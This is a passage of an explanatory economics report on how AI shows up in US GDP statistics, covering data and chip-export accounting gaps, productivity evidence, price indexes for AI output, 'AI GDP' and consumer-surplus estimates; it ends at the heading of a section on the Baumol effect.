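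Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most AI computing currently goes to final users, so they expect AI services to add about as much to GDP as AI investment has. This estimate may be too high, because there are no data on how computing power is divided between final users and other firms, and large customers often negotiate prices below the published ones. GDP is also a gross measure, so it does not deduct the value lost when servers become obsolete.

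### The 2025 accounting rules

The United Nations adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts in 2025. It recommends that countries show AI separately within computer software. Doing so would make AI easier to find in the accounts, but it would not change GDP, because software already counts as investment.

The new treatment of data does change GDP. Under the 2008 rules, the cost of organising information into a database counts as investment, but the cost of collecting the information does not. The 2025 rules treat the data as an asset too, and value data that a firm produces for itself at the cost of production. Suppose the AI firm in the toy economy spends 5 of its wage bill on collecting data it will use for several years. Counting this as investment raises GDP from 260 to 265.

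The change would affect the level of GDP much more than its growth rate, because growth would look faster only while spending on data was growing faster than the rest of the economy. The new rules still don't count the months a firm's staff spend reorganising their work around AI as investment.

### What BEA can isolate

BEA can measure total investment in computers, software and research fairly well, but it cannot separate out the part for AI. Its detailed tables cover thousands of products, including three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but no category contains only AI products (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2026, *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*).

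The other official sources have similar gaps. Trade data mix AI chips with other chips. Employment data count data scientists, many of whom also do work unrelated to AI. In a 2019 survey, 2,590 American companies reported spending on AI research, but the National Science Foundation has not asked about it consistently since. Official statistics also lack price indexes specifically for AI products, so BEA could get real output wrong even if it knew exactly how much people had spent. Highfill and colleagues suggest filling some gaps with company accounts or commercial data.

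In June 2026 BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced that experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy would appear later that year. The statistics cover the production of AI, including data centres, algorithms and energy use, rather than its effects on other industries. Since an executive order of September 2026, BEA has had to use the term "super intelligence", so that term is also useful when searching for the statistics.

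### Computing investment after imports

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Many commentators took this to mean that AI was responsible for almost all of the economy's growth.

GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter and grew by 3.8 per cent in the second, an average of 1.6 per cent. Furman's share is therefore worth about 1.5 percentage points:

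$$0.92 \times 1.6 \approx 1.5$$

This calculation includes the full price of imported equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports of technology products and found that the contribution fell to about 0.3 points in the first quarter and 0.6 in the second:

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.6}{2} = 0.45 \text{ points} \qquad \frac{0.45}{1.6} \approx 28 \text{ per cent of growth}$$

Subtracting imports therefore reduces the share of growth from 92 per cent to about 28 per cent. Carpinelli and colleagues put it at around 20 per cent for the first nine months of 2025, because the rest of the economy grew faster in the third quarter. A contribution in percentage points is a better guide than a share of growth, since 0.45 points would be only 15 per cent of growth in an economy growing by 3 per cent.

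Even 0.45 points is a large contribution from categories that make up about 4 per cent of GDP. But consumer spending added more than technology investment net of imports in each of the first three quarters. In the third, consumer spending added 2.4 points and technology investment net of imports added 0.2. The two technology categories also include ordinary office computers and software unrelated to AI.

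Federal Reserve economists made a similar calculation for later quarters. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, added up software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *AI's hidden boost* (2026) reports their figures for two quarters:

| Contribution to annualised GDP growth, in percentage points | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
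|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 (Furman; Carpinelli and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 (Soto and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 (Soto and colleagues) | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The last two quarters average 0.44 points, almost the same as in the first half of 2025. Much of the difference between the two quarters could come from timing. If a server arrives in December and its owner installs it in January, the import counts toward one quarter and the investment toward the next. BEA should record the server as inventory in between, but neither calculation includes inventories.

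All of these figures depend on which products economists treat as AI. Soto and colleagues mention the alternative of extending the trend from before 2023 and attributing any investment above it to AI. American investment in computing equipment is now about $400 billion a year, nearly three times its 2023 level. If it would have stayed at about $140 billion without AI, then AI accounts for the other $260 billion. This method gets less reliable over time because other things also change the trend.

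AI's contribution to growth also differs from the growth that would have been lost without AI. Without AI, some of the electricians who built data centres would have worked on other buildings, which would make the true effect smaller. But rising AI share prices probably encouraged some shareholders to spend more, and none of these calculations include that spending in AI's contribution.

### The Nvidia gap

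Subtracting imports may understate US GDP, because part of the price of an imported server pays for American chip design. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that this made measured US growth over the previous year about 0.3 percentage points too low.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and pays companies such as TSMC in Taiwan to make them. It then sells them abroad to foreign firms that build servers, and those firms sell the servers to American data centres. Epoch AI gives an example in which Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the data centre pays $50,000 for the chip inside a server:

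| | What the accounts should record | What they do record |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports by Nvidia | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| **US GDP** | **+$30,000** | **$0** |

The export is missing because the chips never cross the American border on their way to the server maker, so customs has no record of the sale. The sale doesn't count as an export of intellectual property either, since TSMC pays Nvidia nothing for the designs. Epoch AI checked every category in which the $30,000 might appear and asked BEA to confirm the analysis. If the same proportions applied to the $3 million server rack in the earlier example, $1.8 million of its price would be American, and building the data centre would have added $3.3 million to GDP instead of $1.5 million.

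The problem does not affect every company that manufactures abroad. Apple usually imports its phones into the United States before adding its profit margin, so the import price leaves out most of the margin. When it sells phones abroad, its foreign subsidiaries usually send the margin back as a payment for intellectual property, which BEA records as an export.

Epoch AI estimated the gap using the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in for the missing exports. It removed one-off charges and matched Nvidia's financial quarters to calendar quarters. In 2025 the missing income averaged about $30 billion a quarter, or roughly 0.4 per cent of that year's GDP. Other American chip designers add little. The estimate could be too high if some chips enter the country at cost, and too low because it leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production.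 Profit from charging more for the same chips raises nominal GDP but not real GDP.

As with data, the missing income affects measured growth only while it grows faster than GDP. A gap of 0.3 percentage points means this income rose by roughly $95 billion in a year.

Epoch AI also extended Nvidia's recent exponential growth and found that the gap would reach almost 2 percentage points by the end of 2028. US GDP might be about $36 trillion by then, so Nvidia's American profits would have to be rising by more than $600 billion a year, about five times their total in 2025. Competition or electricity shortages would probably slow Nvidia down first, so the projection is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

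Gross domestic income (GDI), the total income in the accounts, includes Nvidia's profits and so provides a partial check. Real GDI grew 0.1 percentage points faster than real GDP in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the usual errors in both totals. In the first quarter, GDI was 0.9 per cent lower than GDP, even though GDI includes income that GDP misses.

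The output that Ireland's GDP gained in its 2015 jump should have disappeared from another country's accounts. Nvidia's missing exports, by contrast, do not appear in any country's accounts, because Taiwan correctly records only what Nvidia pays Taiwanese firms. Gross world product is therefore too low as well.

The 2025 international rules explicitly classify sales like Nvidia's as US exports of goods. BEA declined to adopt a similar rule in 2014, partly because it lacked the data. Critics also objected that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote domestic manufacturing. BEA took five years to implement the previous update of the international rules.

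Adding Epoch AI's 0.3 points to Soto and colleagues' estimate for the first quarter of 2026 gives a contribution to growth of about 1 percentage point. The 0.3 points would also raise growth that quarter from 2.1 to about 2.4 per cent, so AI investment and chip design would account for roughly two-fifths of the total.

### Productivity growth so far

AI investment adds to GDP even if nobody benefits from the data centres. To find out whether AI helps people produce more, economists look at productivity, which has been growing faster than usual. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose by 2.9 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the asset manager GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026). Axios cites a figure of 2.5 per cent from Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, compared with an average of 1.6 per cent over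 the previous 20 years.

However, Tedeschi found little change in total factor productivity (TFP). He attributes the faster growth to heavier use of existing capital, such as longer production runs in factories and fuller hotels. Industries that use a lot of AI have faster productivity growth, but they already did before the pandemic.

Official growth accounts for the years up to 2024 also show no rise in TFP growth. BEA (2026) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics divide growth as follows:

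| Contribution to US growth, in percentage points a year | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| **Total growth** | **2.28** | **2.68** |

The economy grew faster after 2021 because labour's contribution to growth more than doubled. About two-thirds of that increase came from workers without a bachelor's degree. TFP growth slowed slightly. But these accounts end before most firms had tried AI, so they provide little evidence of its effect in 2025 or 2026.

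*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) is a Federal Reserve staff review of evidence available up to about June 2026. It concludes that AI's effects on total productivity growth appear small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI very little or not at all. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

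The economist Erik Brynjolfsson reads the recent figures more optimistically. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025 and argued that the United States was starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI. He has also bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 that productivity will grow quickly this decade, though he described it as "more of a reputational bet" (Marketplace, 2025).

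An article from *The Economist*, republished in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, used GDP and total hours worked to estimate that productivity grew by only about 1.9 per cent in 2025. Estimates like these are sensitive to small errors. If output grew by 2.5 per cent and hours by 0.5 per cent, productivity grew by about 2 per cent, but if statisticians later find that hours did not grow, productivity grew by 2.5 per cent.

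Even if Brynjolfsson's figure is right, it doesn't show that AI was the cause. GSFM points out that productivity rises almost automatically when an investment boom raises output and employment barely grows. TFP growth hasn't clearly risen, which is a serious problem for his reading, at least for now.

### Tests that compare industries

If AI is raising productivity, industries that use it heavily should have sped up relative to the rest. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, tested this with data for 61 industries. They classed 11 as AI-intensive, including software publishing and legal services, because their sectors reported the most AI use in 2022. Average TFP growth was:

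| TFP growth a year | Up to 2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| Other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 points |

The two changes differ by about 2.1 points a year, which is statistically significant. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

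That assumption is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when industries were recovering from the pandemic at different speeds. About two-fifths of the result comes from a slowdown in industries that use little AI, which AI is unlikely to have caused. Very few firms used AI at the time, and a sector counted as AI-intensive if only about 7 per cent of its firms were using it in 2022. Even if those firms produced a fifth of the sector's output, AI would have had to raise their TFP by more than 10 per cent a year to explain the result.

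Highfill and Samuels call their findings preliminary. When they classified industries by AI use in 2018 instead, the estimate fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

BEA's later evidence is suggestive at best. With data for 2024 included, nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster TFP growth than the whole economy after 2021, but BEA does not claim that AI was the reason. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, compared the same industries in different states. It found that output since 2020 had grown faster where more workers reported using AI, but the pattern did not appear when the paper used firms' reports of AI use by industry alone.

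Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed group appears to have higher productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time. A gap that opened after firms adopted AI would be better evidence of an effect than a long-standing one.

### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. In 1987, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. According to Highfill and Samuels, economists took about 13 years to agree that computers were contributing substantially to growth.

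Part of the solution was better statistics, including chain-weighting, counting software as investment and wider use of quality-adjusted computer prices. But the production and use of computers also grew faster in the 1990s. Most of the gain in TFP came from the industries that made computers, and researchers found limited evidence of wider benefits to the firms that used them.

In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed a further reason for delay, the productivity J-curve. New technology often requires firms to retrain staff and redesign how they work. This is a kind of investment, but statisticians mostly do not record it. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are reorganising and too high when the investment pays off.

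Suppose a firm normally sells output worth 1,000 a year. In years 1 and 2 it moves 3 per cent of its staff to reorganising its work around AI, which costs it 30 a year in lost output. Each 30 spent this way then adds 6 a year to output. Hours and recorded capital never change:

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded reorganisation | Recorded and unrecorded output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
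| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | |
| 1 | 970 | 30 | 1,000 | −3.0% |
| 2 | 976 | 30 | 1,006 | +0.6% |
| 3 | 1,012 | 0 | 1,012 | +3.7% |
| 4 | 1,012 | 0 | 1,012 | 0% |

Measured TFP first falls to 3 per cent below its starting level and then rises to 1.2 per cent above it, which gives the curve its J shape. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as investment, TFP would not change, because the extra 12 a year is the return on what the firm spent. The 3.7 per cent growth in year 3 is therefore as misleading as the fall in year 1. Someone who saw only the year 3 figure might think AI had caused a productivity boom.

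A fall in measured TFP does not prove that a rise will follow. If the reorganisation had failed, the figures for year 1 would have been the same, but output would only have returned to 1,000.

The amount of reorganisation also limits how much growth a J-curve could hide. If true TFP growth had been 1 percentage point a year higher since 2022 and none of it had appeared in the data, unrecorded reorganisation would have had to increase by about 1 per cent of GDP every year, reaching around $1.3 trillion a year by 2026. That is more than three times current investment in computing equipment, which is hard to believe while most firms use AI so little. A hidden gain of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points a year is much more plausible.

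### A lag, a measurement gap or no effect

Small effects in the data could mean that the gains have not arrived yet, that statisticians are missing them or that AI is not raising productivity much. These explanations lead to different expectations about firms that use AI heavily:

| Evidence | Gains come later | Statistics miss the gains | AI has little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counts of work per hour, such as insurance claims settled correctly | Flat or falling at first, then rising | Already rising | Flat |
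| Measured TFP | Flat or falling at first, then rising | Flat until the statistics improve | Flat |
| Spending on retraining and reorganisation | High at first, then falling | No clear pattern | Falls as firms give up |

Grouping firms by when they adopted AI would help most in identifying a lag. If reorganisation takes three years, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should be pulling ahead in 2026, while those that adopted it in 2025 should still be bearing the costs. Researchers would have to compare each firm with its own earlier performance, because well-run firms may adopt AI sooner and grow faster even without it.

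Direct counts of work are the best way to find a measurement gap. Suppose a law firm's staff complete 20 per cent more cases an hour, to the same standard, while its measured real output per hour stays flat. The price index for legal services is then probably missing a fall in prices. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports that heavier AI use is associated with lower prices to purchasers, so official indexes capture at least some such price changes. Income data can reveal missing output that customers paid for, as with Nvidia, but not benefits that people receive free.

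If AI has little effect, direct counts should stay flat even after several years of heavy use. Trials in which people finish individual tasks faster cannot rule out a small overall effect. Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that such trials usually involve narrow tasks, and that researchers prompt participants to use AI and often train them.

A very large measurement gap in paid output looks unlikely, because GDI has been growing only slightly faster than GDP. The data cannot yet show whether AI's effect is delayed or simply small, since few firms have used AI heavily for several years. AI may also be producing a real gain that is too small to see. The rough calculation based on Korinek and colleagues' inputs put the gain at about 0.15 percentage points of TFP growth a year, while BEA revised its growth estimate for the third quarter of 2026 by six times as much within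 weeks. The joint growth accounts, which BEA updated in April this year, will probably not cover 2025 until spring 2027.

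## Valuing AI output that is cheap or free

Suppose a family pays a translator $8,000 to put a grandmother's memoir into English. The next year another family has a similar memoir, and an AI system translates it equally well as part of a $20 subscription. The effect on GDP depends on whether the translator finds other work, and on whether statisticians treat the subscription as a much cheaper translation:

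| Change between the two years | Translator finds no work | Translator finds work worth $5,000 | Translator finds work worth $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | −$7,980 | −$2,980 | +$20 |
| Real GDP with a correct deflator | $0 | +$5,000 | +$8,000 |
| Real GDP if the deflator misses the price fall | −$7,980 | −$2,980 | +$20 |
| Consumer surplus on the translation | +$7,980 | +$7,980 | +$7,980 |

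The table assumes that the second family spends the money it saves, that other prices stay the same, and that nobody else wanted the computing power.

A correct deflator for translations would fall by 99.75 per cent. Dividing $20 by 0.0025 gives $8,000, so the $20 translation would count for as much real output as the $8,000 one. But if the price index tracks only what human translators charge, it does not change, and statisticians record a fall in real output from $8,000 to $20.

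Consumer surplus rises by $7,980 whatever happens to the translator, so it cannot show on its own whether the country has gained. If the translator finds no work, their $8,000 loss cancels out the family's $7,980 gain and the AI company's $20. Real GDP with a correct deflator includes all three.

The result is different if the buyer is a business. If a publisher replaces the translator with AI and sells the book at the same price as before, the publisher's value added rises by $7,980. GDP then stays the same even if the translator finds no work, and statisticians don't need a deflator for translations to get the total right.

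### A price index for AI output

To apply a correct deflator to the whole economy, statisticians would need to know how fast the price of AI output is falling. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimated this for the United States in four steps:

1. They started from projections of how much electricity AI data centres use, and converted it into hours of work by each type of chip.
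2. They multiplied those hours by the lowest contract price for renting each chip. The result is what the computing would cost to rent, including on chips that AI companies own, rather than a total of actual payments.
3. For the use of finished models, known as inference, they took prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. They grouped models by benchmark score, followed the cheapest one in each group and combined the groups in a monthly Fisher index. The price per token fell by about 97 per cent a year. Answers also got about 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the fall to 94 per cent.
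4. For training, they used an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a model of a given quality by about two-thirds a year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Growth in quality-adjusted inference | | 3,798% | 3,754% |
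| Growth in quality-adjusted training | | 782% | 788% |
| **Growth in quality-adjusted AI output** | | **2,290%** | **2,271%** |

Spending on inference grew about 2.45-fold in 2024, and each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much, so inference output grew 39-fold. The companion policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), attributes more of the overall growth to better algorithms than to new data centres or better chips.

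Korinek and McKelvey had almost no data on how AI companies divide computing between training and inference, so they assumed an equal split and took the simple average of the two growth rates as the rate for total output. Output would have grown by about 1,400 per cent in 2025 if 80 per cent of computing went to training, and by about 3,200 per cent if 80 per cent went to inference. A Fisher index of the two parts would give about 1,750 per cent for 2024 instead of 2,290. All of these rates are very high, so the split matters less than the price index.

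### How fast the price is really falling

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks, found much slower price falls. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval 10 to 59 per cent). Following the same models from month to month gave a fall of only 7 per cent. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model, but they release better ones at similar prices.

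Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found a quality-adjusted fall of about 70 per cent a year and the same pattern of new models replacing price cuts. The last column below combines each price index with Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of spending growth in 2025:

| Price index | Fall in price a year | Inference output in 2025 compared with 2024 |
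|---|---|---|
| Zhu, following the same models | 7% | 2.6 times |
| Zhu, adjusting for capability | 40% | 4 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70% | 8 times |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39 times |

The indexes cover different periods and represent different buyers. Korinek and McKelvey's index measures prices for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu argues that a deflator has to cover models of every quality, which an index of the cheapest ones does not. But Zhu's main index gives every listing of a model equal weight, however many people use it. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, prices fell by about 86 per cent a year with equal weights and 95 per cent with weights based on use. The usage-weighted figure is close to Korinek and McKelvey's, although the sample is small and comes from a single marketplace.

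The capability scale is also open to doubt because some models may have seen benchmark questions during training, which would inflate their scores. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price fall slowed from 40 to 29 per cent a year and the data no longer ruled out a price rise. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which benchmarks can measure poorly even when they rank models well.

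Customers want finished tasks rather than tokens. If answers became 2.2 times as long each year while the price per token fell by 40 per cent, the price per answer would rise by 32 per cent. But more capable models may need fewer tokens per task (Federal Reserve 2026). Zhu could not tell whether the price per task had fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold, or 92 per cent, a year since 2023.

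Even a perfect price index for a given benchmark score would not measure what the improvement is worth to users. Extra speed and power may matter less beyond a certain point, so Conversable Economist warns that 2,000 per cent more quality-adjusted output need not mean 2,000 per cent more value. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. The 94 per cent is best read as the saving available to a customer who needs only a fixed level of performance and shops around.

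### What "AI GDP" counts

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a separate total called AI GDP. They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that trades with the human economy. AI GDP is what the island produces minus the electricity and labour it imports:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | $18.5 billion | $45.2 billion | $109.6 billion |
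| Revenue from AI services | $27.7 billion | $67.8 billion | $164.4 billion |
| Minus electricity | $2.3 billion | $5.9 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Minus labour | $1.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $11.3 billion |
| **AI GDP** | **$41.9 billion** | **$102.5 billion** | **$250.7 billion** |

Chips add nothing when AI companies install them, because people make them off the island. The revenue figures are also estimates, because Korinek and McKelvey assume that AI companies earn 1.5 times what they spend on inference computing.

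AI GDP cannot simply be added to ordinary GDP, which already includes household subscriptions and most spending on training. Ordinary GDP also includes the AI services that firms buy, as part of the value of what those firms produce. AI GDP is more useful for showing how large the AI sector is and how fast it is growing, since official statistics spread the sector over many industries.

After adjusting for price changes, Korinek and McKelvey find that AI GDP grew by about 2,600 per cent a year and reached $31.2 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 dollars, which is roughly the GDP of the United States. Customers spent $164 billion on AI services and would have bought only a tiny part of that output at prices close to those of 2023, so the figure does not mean that AI produced as much as the rest of the economy.

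Counting training as investment also makes AI GDP look more durable than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter falls by 96 per cent in its first year, mostly because rivals release better models. The market grew so fast that the typical model's revenue in dollars hardly fell, but its owner had to keep investing to hold its position. Zhang and colleagues estimate that net investment in individual models is only a seventh to a quarter of gross investment. If all $110 billion of computing used for training in 2025 had gone into individual models, it would have added $16–27 billion to their net value. Some of what developers learn carries over to later models and loses value more slowly.

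### When the customer is another firm

Firms buy much of AI's output to make something else, which limits how much a better AI deflator could change GDP. In the toy economy, the law firm buys AI services for 60 and sells advice for 200. Suppose those amounts stay the same while the price of AI falls by 94 per cent, and clients receive the same advice as before:

| Value added at first-year prices | First year | Second year |
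|---|---|---|
| AI firm's sales to the law firm | 60 | 1,000 |
| Law firm | 140 | −800 |
| **Total** | **200** | **200** |

The AI firm's real output rises to 60 ÷ 0.06, or 1,000, but the law firm has also used 1,000 worth of AI to produce advice worth 200. Chain-weighting would make the split between the two firms less absurd. Total output rises only if clients get more or better advice, and statisticians need a good price index for legal advice to measure the increase.

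Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final output. They call this an upper bound. It is high partly because old prices strongly influence the result when prices fall sharply. AI computing averaged about half a per cent of US GDP over 2024 and 2025, so a 24-fold rise in its output, spread evenly over a year, would add only about 1.6 per cent to a chain-weighted total.

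They are concerned about the future, and do not claim that errors in AI prices currently change headline growth much. Better computer chips and free websites still needed people to use them, whereas AI may replace the people. Its price might then fall more slowly, because it would compete mainly with human labour rather than with last year's AI. In that case, more of the growth in AI output would appear in GDP.

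### Adding free goods with GDP-B

A price index cannot help with services that cost nothing in both years. GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits, adds an estimate of what free and new goods are worth to the people who use them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, give two ways of calculating it. The simpler one adds the payment people would need to be as well off without the free good:

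$$T = \text{GDP} + (m \times N) \qquad\qquad \text{GDP-B growth factor} = \frac{T_1 / T_0}{P}$$

Here $m$ is the yearly payment a typical user would need, $N$ is the number of users and $P$ is the factor by which prices have risen. $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the totals in the first and last years.

To estimate $m$ for Facebook, the researchers offered 2,885 American users a payment to give it up for a month. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from 12 amounts between $1 and $1,000. The researchers said they would carry out one in every 200 choices, and they checked whether the selected participants who had agreed to give up Facebook stayed off it. Participants therefore had a reason to answer honestly, since a careless answer could lose them money or a month of access.

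The estimated median was $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year. For 202 million users, that adds $102 billion to GDP in 2017 and nothing in 2003, before Facebook existed. This raises real growth over the 14 years from 28.82 to 29.50 per cent, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

The other calculation uses the price at which nobody would want Facebook, similar to Hausman's virtual price, and gives 0.11 points a year. It is less reliable because the result depends on a few extreme answers. The estimated gain averages $16 billion a year without the offers of $1 and $1,000, and $72 billion with them. More than a fifth of the people offered $1,000 refused it, and it is hard to believe that all of them valued Facebook that highly.

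### What AI chatbots are worth to their users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used a similar survey for AI. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for an amount between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user would have needed $124.50. With 115 million adult users, consumer surplus was:

$$\$124.50 \times 115.3 \text{ million} \times 12 \approx \$172 \text{ billion a year}$$

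The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. An earlier estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. The latest figure, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users grew between March and July, but the value per user fell slightly.

Most users value AI at far less than the mean. The median valuation in March 2026 was about $11.50 a month. Multiplying that by the number of users gives $16 billion a year, close to the $14.2 billion that AI companies were expected to earn from consumers worldwide in 2025. The mean is the right figure for estimating a total, because some people may gain a great deal. But the finding that consumers gain far more than AI companies earn depends on a minority of users with very high valuations. The simpler Facebook calculation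 used the median to avoid this problem.

The AI offers were also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by exaggerating. People usually name a higher figure when asked what they would accept to give something up than when asked what they would pay for it. But $172 billion might be too low, because the calculation stops at $500 a month, which 12 per cent of respondents refused, and because a year without AI might be more than 12 times as bad as a month.

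Adding the surplus to GDP would count some benefits twice. Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, and if it helped them earn or produce more, GDP may already include part of that gain.

Taken at face value, $183 billion is about 0.6 per cent of US GDP. The increase of $67 billion over the year to July 2026 would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth. That is a large benefit from a few products, but much too small to support the idea that an economic boom is going unmeasured because AI services are free.

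### "Dark output" and replacement cost

SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* makes the much larger claim that "dark output" could eventually make up most economic activity. The term means valuable work by AI that official statistics miss or distort, including work that people used to do and work that nobody did before because it was too expensive. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells data on the subject to subscribers.

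Its best example is a simple will, whose price fell from about $400 to $150 over 30 years and could fall to 50 cents with AI. Statisticians have no standard unit of legal work, so they rely on an index of what lawyers charge. If people write simple wills with AI and lawyers keep only the difficult cases, the average fee could rise. The statistics would then show higher prices and lower output even though people had as many wills as before. This error is plausible, and it matches the case of the family's translation.

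In a less convincing example, SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP falls by $9,990 when a firm stops buying a personnel service for $10,000 and does the same work itself with $10 of AI. But the service was an input, like the publisher's translation. If the firm's own sales stay the same, its value added rises by $9,990 and GDP does not change. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on, nominal GDP falls, but so do prices that statisticians already collect.

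SemiAnalysis also estimates that American employers pay about $1.5 trillion for tasks that current AI could help with or take over. It says this figure measures exposed labour, not dark output, and that most of its evidence shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

Replacement cost values dark output at what a person would have charged for the same work. A literature review that costs $2 with AI counts as $2,000 if that was the old price. This is reasonable for someone who used to pay $2,000, but it overstates the value of most new work, which hardly anybody would have bought at the old price. SemiAnalysis makes the same point, noting that people now commission a review before every project because it costs $2.

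Suppose that one family a year had a memoir translated at $8,000, and that 1,000 do so at $20. Replacement cost values the translations at $8 million. What the families gained depends on how demand responded as the price fell:

| Way of valuing 1,000 translations | Value |
|---|---|
| What the families pay | $20,000 |
| Consumer surplus gained, if each 1 per cent price cut raises demand by the same percentage | about $78,000 |
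| Consumer surplus gained, if demand follows a straight line | about $4 million |
| Replacement cost | $8 million |

Nobody has observed demand at prices between $20 and $8,000, so the data cannot show which curve is right. The straight line implies that about 500 families would have paid $4,000, which seems unlikely. Using replacement cost goes further and implies that all 1,000 would have paid $8,000. This is the same mistake as valuing modern computers at 1970 prices, and the error grows as AI gets cheaper and people use it for less important things. Replacement cost is still useful for describing how much human work the same job would take, as long as nobody treats it as income.

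### Bad measurement or the wrong measure

Critics of GDP often combine two complaints. One is that statisticians measure GDP badly, for example by missing a fall in the price of wills. Better price indexes and new surveys can in principle fix this. The other is that GDP leaves out much of what makes people better off, because it measures production. Collis, one of the economists behind GDP-B, makes the same distinction and argues that production becomes a poor guide to welfare when digital goods are free. Kuznets warned in 1934 against judging a nation's welfare by its national income.

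The criticism that GDP leaves out the value of free AI output is separate from the criticism that its price indexes are misleading, and confusing the two leads to common errors. Finding $183 billion of consumer surplus does not show that official GDP growth is wrong, because GDP was never meant to count free chatbots. Pointing out that GDP does not measure welfare also does not answer the criticism that the price index for legal services is misleading.

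Some AI output is hard to classify as either market production or unpaid work at home. If the family uploads the memoir and the AI system returns a finished translation, the AI company has produced the translation, and real GDP should count it in full if the deflator is correct. If a daughter spends 40 evenings guiding the system and correcting its drafts, much of the work is unpaid, and GDP excludes it just as it excludes cleaning your own house. Real GDP should then fall when the family stops paying a translator, even though the family still gets a translation.

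Paul Schreyer, the OECD's director of statistics, has suggested treating free digital services as something households combine with their own time to produce leisure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that he favours separate accounts for such production, linked to GDP but not included in it. These accounts could record what chatbots do for households without making GDP depend on survey answers about going without AI for months. Governments could still use GDP as a measure of the income they can tax, which consumer surplus does not provide.

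## Why faster technological progress need not raise measured growth

Faster technological progress could leave measured growth unchanged, or lower it, even if statisticians knew every price and quantity exactly and valued free chatbots correctly. Real GDP growth is the average of each product's growth, weighted by its share of spending, and people often spend a smaller share of their money on products that become abundant. The products that improve fastest may therefore have little effect on the average.

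### The Baumol effect

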